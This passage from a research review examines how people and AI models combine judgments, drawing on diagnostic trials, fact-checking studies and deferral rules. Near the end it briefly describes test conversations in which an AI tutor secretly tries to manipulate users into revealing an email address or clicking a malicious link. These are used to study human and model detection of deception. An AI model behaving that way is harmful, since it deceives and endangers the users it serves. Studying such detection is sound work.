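Φ( (*τ*ₕ + *βτ*ₐ) / √(2[*τ*ₕ + *β*(*β* + 2*λ*)*τ*ₐ]) )

The overlap *λ* appears only in the denominator, so more overlap always lowers the team's accuracy. In the examples below, the person, working alone, is right 76% of the time (*τ*ₕ = 1) and takes the AI's evidence at face value.

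| AI alone | Clues that the person already has | Team | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 30% | 78.5% | Team |
| 69% | 90% | 75.3% | Person alone |
| 89% | 30% | 88.0% | AI alone |

The AI is equally accurate in the top two rows, but it helps only when most of its clues are new to the person. In the bottom row, the AI is so much more accurate that the person's way of combining the evidence makes their joint result slightly worse than the AI's alone.

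Kong and colleagues prove that a person who ignores overlap can do worse with the AI than alone only if *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2. Someone who takes the AI at face value can therefore do worse only if they already know more than half of its clues. Giving the AI less weight makes harm less likely, so some distrust can protect people who count evidence twice. But it also makes them miss more of the useful information a strong AI provides.

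Kong's formula also shows that double counting usually does little harm. If the person takes the AI's evidence at face value (*β* = 1), double counting lowers their accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points, even if they already knew all of the AI's clues. The loss is small because the shared evidence is right more often than wrong, and counting it twice changes only close decisions. If the person gives the AI's evidence double weight, the largest possible loss rises to about 3.5 points.

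WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's press release, overstates the result. It says that a team with a lot of overlap and correlation neglect will do worse than either member alone. In Kong's model, such a team can do worse than the better member, but never worse than both. The release also says that a more capable AI harms the team more. That is true only up to a point, because the loss shrinks again as the AI approaches the person's ability.

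### What the theory implies for the hiring experiment

In the second half of the hiring experiment, participants had both of the ratings behind the model's advice, so the overlap was nearly complete. Kong's model predicts that when the overlap is complete and the AI's evidence is weaker than the person's, anyone who ignores the overlap will lose accuracy, however little weight they give the advice. Reasoning that makes people trust the advice more would add to the loss.

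This prediction assumes that people use all the information in the ratings, which real participants may not have done. If the model weighed education and experience better than they did, its advice was useful even though it contained no new facts.

Participants who saw the reasoning agreed with the model more often, although in principle reasoning should help people avoid double counting by showing what the advice is based on. If every argument concerns education and experience, a reader can tell that the model had no information they lacked, which they couldn't tell from "do not hire" alone. The researchers had also told participants that the model didn't have the rating.

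The extensive reasoning could also lead people to double count evidence. In the published example, all three reasons rest on the same two ratings, so a reader who treated them as three separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident. Agreement was only 0.4 points higher with three reasons than with one, so there is little sign that people did this.

A display designed for people with private information might list the facts the model used, show how close the decision was and include a question about what else the person knows. Chen and colleagues did not test such a display, so their result is evidence only against showing one-sided reasons.

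### People who gave the AI too little weight

Kong and colleagues applied their theory to 2,199 cases from ChatBench, the dataset of chats with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B that Riedl and Weidmann also analysed. In each case, a participant answered a question before the AI recommended a definite option.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
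| Estimated overlap | 7% | 13% |

Across both models, people got 61.2% right alone and 82.4% with the AI. But those who worked with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone (*p* = 0.002), and those who worked with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

Riedl and Weidmann's figures implied a lead of roughly 8 points over GPT-4o, which seems to conflict with this analysis, but the two cover different cases. In Riedl and Weidmann's analysis, GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama 39%, far below their scores here. An AI is probably more confident and more often right when it commits to an option, so leaving out the cases where it doesn't raises its score. People may therefore have contributed most where the AI gave no clear answer.

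The ChatBench data can't show whether double counting does harm, because people's evidence overlapped too little with the AI's. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. At that weight, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before the AI could make people do worse than they would alone. The actual overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

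The method also partly explains the low weight. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. Participants saw only one conversation, so they could not know whether the AI would give the same answer 49 times out of 50 or 26. Some of their caution was therefore reasonable.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a better-calibrated person. When the participant's first answer and the AI's differed, a statistical rule chose between them using the participant's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while real participants did so in 70%. The rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone.

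With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is because participants could read Llama's reply and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. If so, reading the reply helped people decide when to trust a weak model, even though, unlike the rule, they had no access to Llama's record on each question. This is plausible but untested, because the study had no group that saw only Llama's answers.

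## Doctors and other expert judges

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students. Experts might benefit more from a model's reasoning because they can check it. If a model diagnoses a brain abscess because the scan shows a bright ring, a radiologist can look for the ring, and also knows that some tumours produce one. But radiologists read similar explanations from colleagues every day, so they may trust a wrong diagnosis that is written the same way. Experts may also ignore the model because they prefer their own judgment.

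### Radiologists with a short reasoning trace

The most direct test comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI, and the other three saw advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4 in different formats:

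- a standard output, which gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, ranked, with a short justification for each
- a chain of thought, which reasoned towards one diagnosis in about 190 words

| Format | Model alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
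| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the explanation was itself correct.)

The radiologists who saw the chain of thought did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw the standard output, although the true difference could be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The model alone still outperformed every group.

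The radiologists in the chain-of-thought group kept at least 91% of the model's right diagnoses, so rejecting the rest lowered their accuracy by at most about seven percentage points. Correcting about 37% of the model's wrong diagnoses would have made up for a loss of that size. They rejected 70% of the wrong diagnoses but still finished below the model, so they must have replaced too few of them with the right one.

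Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. This is true in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, which people followed even when the first one was wrong, but not in comparison with the standard output, with which people accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as they did with the chain of thought. They also accepted right diagnoses about as often when the explanation was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%). They may have recognised those diagnoses themselves or missed the mistakes in the explanation.

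Part of the 7.2-point lead came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed one more case out of 20 correctly when asked to reason step by step. If radiologists keep about 90% of the model's right diagnoses and correct up to 30% of its wrong ones, that extra case adds 3 to 4.5 points to their score. The chain of thought still led in an analysis that accounted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But in the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, its lead was 94.0% to 89.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those cases were fairly easy (radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right), so they left less room for reasoning to help.

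A current reasoning model's trace can be many times longer than 190 words. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) withheld the traces from doctors largely because they were too long to read before seeing a patient. The researchers also doubted that traces would improve diagnosis, partly because the model's confidence in them was unrelated to whether it was right. They didn't test this by showing the traces to anyone.

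### Other trials, which varied the tool or the order of work

Several other trials scored doctors alone, a model alone, and doctors working with the model on the same kind of case. None compared doctors who saw the model's reasoning with doctors who saw only its answer, so the trials can show whether doctors with the model beat the model alone, but not what effect the reasoning had.

The best-known early result is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises. Fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it.

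Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the cases and the marking scheme with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. The model gave its own assessment, then wrote a comparison with the doctor's, listing where they agreed and disagreed and commenting on both. Doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored 87% or 90%; the paper gives different figures in different places. Doctors working with the model did not score significantly lower than the model alone, but the model's score is based on only 30 responses.

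These doctors may have gained more than those in the 2024 trial because their model was customised. They were also more used to AI, as only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in 2024. The marking scheme matters too, because only four of its 19 points were for the final diagnosis and next steps. Most of the rest were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, which language models do well.

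*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) had 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. A case counted as correct if the participant's top three diagnoses included the right one.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors on multiple-choice questions. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer of a system called CORA with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited, rather than its reasoning.

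*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 hard cases of hormone disorders. Some doctors made a diagnosis before seeing the output of an AI agent called PULSE, and others saw it from the start.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Model alone | Doctors with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
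| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, junior specialists | 34.6% | 57.3% | 45.1–59.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, residents | 23.4% | 57.3% | 48.8–62.2% |

(CORA's 87.5% follows from the published counts of doctors' decisions.)

In the first four trials, the doctors did better with the model than without it, though only slightly in the 2024 trial. The model alone did better than either. The last two rows give the range of individual scores. The best resident got 51 of the 82 cases right with PULSE's help, and PULSE alone got 47. That resident was the best of 11 assisted doctors, so the four-case lead may well be luck.

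### Doctors lost more by rejecting good advice

These pairs lost more points when the expert rejected a right answer than when the expert was persuaded by a wrong one. When doctors in the kidney trial started with a wrong diagnosis and saw a correct suggestion, they adopted it only 85 of 178 times. Only one of their 69 initially correct responses became incorrect after a wrong suggestion. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes similar behaviour among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but they gained nothing from it on average because they gave its output too little weight.

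The dermatology figures give enough detail to calculate both rates in the formula. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 577 of those (*a* = 0.90). CORA was wrong in the other 92, and the doctors were right in 31 of those (*r* = 0.34). They therefore lost 67 of CORA's right answers and corrected 31 of its wrong ones. At these rates, the doctors would do better than a model alone only if it were right less than about 76% of the time.

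In all 31 rescues, the doctor had started with the right answer and kept it. In the 44 cases where the doctor and CORA were both wrong at first, the doctor never went on to find the right answer, so reading CORA's sources didn't correct any of these errors.

Doctors also rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. The table covers the cases in which either CORA's answer or the doctor's first answer was right, but not both.

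| Doctor's rating of the citations | CORA right: doctor switched to its answer | CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The ratings helped to separate CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. In these disagreements, CORA was right 84% of the time when doctors found support for its answer and 67% when they found none. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, most doctors who had been right gave up their own answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease without establishing the diagnosis.

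The same counts show how hard it is to beat a strong model by checking it. Even when doctors found no support, CORA was right in 50 cases and they were right in 25, so they would have done better to follow it in those cases too.

This is weak evidence that the citations themselves changed anyone's mind. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone already convinced by the answer may have rated its sources more generously. The study also had no group without citations, and the most worrying figure comes from only 23 decisions.

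### Whether more expertise helps

Comparing more and less expert readers is a better way to test whether expertise protects people from persuasive reasoning. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions and rationales from OpenAI models. When the rationales were of higher quality, readers had 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. Readers with more expertise had 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

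In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a chest mass as a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and gave a well-argued rationale based on the scan. Four of five readers accepted it. In another, the model correctly identified a fungal infection, and three readers who had been wrong changed their answers.

Experts therefore seem harder to mislead, though good arguments still mislead some of them. However, the researchers didn't assign good and bad rationales at random. A wrong diagnosis that fits the scan well is easier to argue for and easier to believe without any argument, so some of the effect may come from the cases themselves. The article also gives no score for readers and model together, so it can't show whether the more expert readers beat the model.

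People can also become more confident in their mistakes. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 76 doctors five cases each. Those with internet search got 28.0% right, and those who also had a reasoning model called RaDaR got 49.4%. But doctors with RaDaR were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for doctors with only search. The trial didn't score RaDaR alone on those cases, so we can't tell whether doctors and RaDaR did better together than RaDaR would have alone. It also didn't vary what RaDaR displayed, so we don't know whether seeing the reasoning caused the extra confidence.

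The experts most likely to achieve synergy are largely missing from these trials. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams did best when the people were better than the AI on their own. Only one doctor in the endocrinology study, a senior specialist, did better alone than PULSE, getting 65.9% of the 82 cases right compared with 57.3%. With one specialist and so few cases, that lead could be chance. The researchers gave PULSE's help only to junior specialists and residents, so nobody knows whether the senior specialist would have done better with it.

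### When the expert's view goes into the model

A doctor can also contribute before the model answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a brain-scan study in which readers wrote down what they saw and three models made diagnoses from those descriptions. The models were right 79% to 84% of the time when neuroradiologists wrote the descriptions, while the lowest score was in the low seventies when radiology residents wrote them. A "model-alone" score in such a study already includes a person's work, so a hospital could not get the same result by removing the expert.

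Giving the model a diagnosis as well as a description is riskier. When doctors went first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, they pasted their own answers into the chat, and the model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, 48% of the model's lists included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the model went first, only 3% of its lists included all three diagnoses from a doctor working separately on the same case.

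The model's assessment therefore partly repeated the doctor's. A doctor who reads it as a second opinion may count their own view twice, the mistake that Kong and colleagues studied. Having the model answer before it receives the doctor's view would avoid this. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that health-care teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. But doctors who see the model's answer first may anchor on it.

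### Judgments with no right answer yet

The diagnoses in these trials had an accepted right answer, but many expert judgments don't. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes panels that decide which early-stage ideas to pursue before anyone has built the product, and often before the idea is fully specified.

Suppose half the members of such a panel see an AI's recommendation to reject an idea, and the other half also see a written rationale. If the second half reject the idea more often, the rationale has persuaded them. But without a right answer to score the panel and the AI against, researchers can't tell whether the rationale improved the decision or whether the panel and the AI together beat the AI alone.

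Waiting a few years would solve only part of the problem, because researchers could see which of the chosen ideas succeeded but would rarely learn how the rejected ones would have done. They could instead score each decision by whether it matched the verdict of senior experts, but experts can share a bias. *Innovating with Generative AI* cites evidence that people associate novelty with impracticality, even when they say they value creativity. If an AI's rationale describes a new idea as impractical, the panel and the senior experts may all reject it, and researchers would score that decision as correct even if the idea would have succeeded.

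## Combining human and model judgments without showing the reasoning

People who see a model's answer and reasoning often end up repeating its mistakes. One way to avoid this is to have people answer without seeing the model's output. The model answers every question, people answer some of them, and a fixed rule determines whose answer is used. The model's reasoning then can't persuade anyone, but no one judges the two answers on their merits before one is chosen.

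### Sending only the doubtful items to people

The usual rule relies on the model's confidence:

1. The model answers each item.
2. A program reads the model's confidence, either by asking the model for a percentage or by repeating the question and counting how often the answer stays the same.
3. If the confidence is above a threshold, the model's answer stands.
4. If not, the item goes to a person, whose answer replaces the model's.

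Cohen and colleagues' selection rule for visual puzzles was a variant of this.

Suppose the shop uses the rule for ten returns, with a threshold of 60%. To test the rule, the clerk also works out all ten dates without the model.

| Return | Model's confidence | Model | Clerk | Answer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | right | right | model's, right |
| 2 | 97% | right | wrong | model's, right |
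| 3 | 95% | right | right | model's, right |
| 4 | 93% | wrong | right | model's, wrong |
| 5 | 90% | right | wrong | model's, right |
| 6 | 88% | wrong | wrong | model's, wrong |
| 7 | 85% | right | wrong | model's, right |
| 8 | 58% | wrong | right | clerk's, right |
| 9 | 55% | right | wrong | clerk's, wrong |
| 10 | 50% | wrong | right | clerk's, right |

The model alone gets six dates right, the clerk alone gets five, and the combination gets seven. The rule corrects the model's errors on returns 8 and 10 but gets return 9 wrong, where the model was right. It also gets return 4 wrong, though the clerk had it right, because the model was confident in its wrong date. Both the model and the clerk were wrong on return 6, so no rule for combining their answers could have got it right.

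If a share *s* of the items goes to people, who get *h* of them right where the model would have got *m*, the gain over the model alone is

*T* − *p* = *s*(*h* − *m*)

In the example, that is 0.3 × (2/3 − 1/3), or one date in ten. People who are worse than the model overall can still raise the score if they are better on the items they receive.

### A gain in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the rule at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, used the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share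 of usable runs that agreed. The model-alone score therefore already includes the benefit of repeated attempts, which makes it a fair baseline.

The AI got 87.7% right, and a majority vote of online workers got 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI got 60.5% right and people got 71.3%. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly above the AI alone. The formula gives the same gain of 1.6 points, which is 14.6% of the sentences times people's 10.8-point lead on them.

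This is synergy in the full sense, but the gain is small. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which biases the result upward. However, the combination also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Evidence helped the fact-checkers more than reasoning

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences. They compared ten groups of about 70 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The AI had written its reasoning before its verdict, so the fullest displays included a reasoning trace, though a short and orderly one.

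| Shown to people | AI right | AI wrong | All doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly raised accuracy. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. On sentences the AI judged wrongly, showing only its overall verdict did not significantly lower people's accuracy, but adding evidence and reasoning did, so the fuller display made people more likely to accept the AI's errors.

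At the rates in the table, people would do better with the fuller display than with the quotations if the model were right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the model alone would do better than people with either display. Persuasive reasoning therefore helps mainly on items that the rule should have left to the model.

When people saw the quotations, the combination reached 91.3%, two points more than when they had no help. Practice probably explains some of that gain, because the unaided answers came from the first round of the study, while many of the people who saw quotations could have taken part before. In a later round, when both groups had more experience, the combination scored 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. In that round, people who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, did worse on the doubtful sentences than people with no help (70.0%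 against 74.1%).

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) calculated in advance which cases people should handle. They gave people statements to check, along with an AI's estimate of the chance that each was true, and measured how often people were right at each level of the estimate. If people who see an estimate of 95% are right only 85% of the time, they would do better to follow the AI, so the AI should decide those cases by itself. The best policy in the experiment left the confident cases to the AI and gave people the uncertain ones together with the AI's estimate. Leaving out the estimate made a negligible difference. Although the experiment showed people estimates rather than reasoning, the result suggests that most of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, not from what people saw.

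That experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy still sent some cases to people but scored negligibly better than the AI alone. The gain that Jain and colleagues found, also with a 2024 model, may likewise be smaller with a newer one.

### How many of the model's errors people can correct

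Fact-checking may be an unusually favourable case, because anyone can look things up. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving the user. They used GPT-5-mini as the model and had 420 online workers answer without its help. They dropped one source, on which the model got 98.3% right, and tested combined human and model judgments on 952 of the remaining items.

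The model got 68.9% right and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. The best combination got 69.3%, which is about four more items out of 952 than the model alone. A study of this size had almost no chance of distinguishing such a small gain from luck.

A simple count limits what any rule could have achieved. Write Ω for the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong, and *R* for the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. A perfect rule would always pick the right answer if either had it, and would score

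*p* + Ω

In this study Ω was 8.9%, so a perfect rule would have reached only about 77.8%. People's accuracy is *p* + Ω − *R*, so a perfect rule can beat the more accurate of people and the model by at most the smaller of Ω and *R*. For the ten returns, Ω is three items and *R* is four, so the shop could gain at most three dates over the model.

Real rules get much less because they also send people items from *R*. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which items to send. People were right and the model wrong on about 85 items in the whole test set, but only 19 of these were among the 122 items where the model was least confident. Most of the errors that people could have corrected were like return 4, where the model's output showed little uncertainty.

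On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor sometimes tried to manipulate the user. People noticed attempts to coax out a researcher's email address that the model missed, and the model detected suspicious links that people missed. Someone who knew this could send each kind of case to whoever was better at it, but they couldn't learn it from the model's confidence.

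A larger follow-up found more room for improvement from combining judgments, but no better way to achieve it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 416 people 3,957 items, such as judging whether a robot's plan was dangerous. People got 62.5% right and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Ω was 12.7%, so a perfect rule for combining their answers would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

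Part of the room for improvement comes from the choice of tasks, since Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%. Still, people could raise a model's score more than a second model could. On the test items, picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Google's Gemini gave it would have scored 74.9%. Doing the same with people and either model would have scored at least 78.1%, because the two models were wrong on the same items more often than people and either model were.

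### Showing the top two answers, or handing out subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the items on which the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In the second, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and proposed an answer to each. People had to answer about a fifth of the subtasks, those on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then assembled the final answer.

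| Help given | Accuracy when the model was right (46 items) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The only statistically significant change was a 17.4-point rise in people's accuracy on items the model got right, when they saw its top two answers. Seeing the two answers raised people's overall accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The accuracy of a majority vote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

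People shown two suggestions tended to favour the first, although the second should help them correct the model when the first is wrong. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three answers in random order, without the model's confidence, but it didn't help much. When the model's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one deception dataset and 16% on a dataset about users' preferences. Either the model gave better arguments for its top answer, or the same features of the question misled both the people and the model.

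In that study, people with help corrected fewer of the models' errors. On items that Sonnet got wrong, a majority vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the three answers. With a version of the subtask method that used Gemini, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points respectively, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not record assigning people to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these changes.

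Xu and colleagues saw no such fall, perhaps because they offered help only where the model was unsure. Of the questions the model got wrong there, unaided people answered just 19.3% correctly, so the model's help could spoil few correct answers. Shi and colleagues offered help on every item, including many where the model was confidently wrong and people would have been right on their own.

Subtasks helped when a question consisted of separate facts to look up. On questions such as who won the election in the year a certain politician was born, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, though on only 20 items. Accuracy also rose on questions about long stories, but people answered almost none of those subtasks, so the gain came from the model. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8% (one of 12 items).

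On the deception tasks, the subtask method got every item wrong. In one conversation, an AI gardening tutor secretly tried to make the user click a malicious link. The model split this item into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered all ten correctly without considering that question.

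### What a reasoning trace could add

These counts separate failures where neither the person nor the model has the right answer from failures where one of them has it but the rule picks the other's answer.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Model wrong, people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |

The best combination in the study by Xu and colleagues fell 30.7 points short of a perfect score. The human and the model were both wrong on items that made up 22.2 of those points. The other 8.5, just over a quarter of the shortfall, came from misplaced trust, where one of them was right but the rule chose the other's answer. In the study by Shi and colleagues, misplaced trust could account for at most 37% of the model's errors. Both shares are probably too high, because someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will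 be right on about half of the model's mistakes, and no rule can reliably distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

A trace can help with the missing answers only if it contains something that people lacked, such as a fact or an option that the model considered and then dropped. The quotations in the fact-checking study supplied facts, and people used them well. But on two of the datasets in the trial with three suggested answers, people rarely chose the right answer when the model's top answer was wrong, even though the right answer was shown to them. They would probably do no better if the right answer appeared somewhere in a long trace.

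A trace seems better suited to the problem of misplaced trust. Unlike a confidence score, it might show why an answer is wrong, even when the model's confidence is high. But to find such mistakes, people would have to read the traces for all the answers that the rule now accepts without review. They would also have to be selective about when to overrule the model. Based on figures from Xu and colleagues, people were right and the model wrong on about 85 test items, while the model was right and people wrong on about 266. A reader who always trusted their own answer in these cases would lose about three items for each one gained.

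Experts also find it hard to combine their own judgment with a model's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. They did improve when given information about the case that the AI lacked.

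People who read the trace can also lose the independent view that makes them worth consulting, as seems to have happened to the fact-checkers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. A program could read the trace instead. Shi and colleagues trained one to estimate, from a question, a trace and an answer, whether the answer was right, and used the estimate to choose between the model and people. The traces came from a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B. None of the methods they tried on that model, including this one, consistently beat both the model alone and the people alone. A stronger program might, but the model could then use that program to correct itself.
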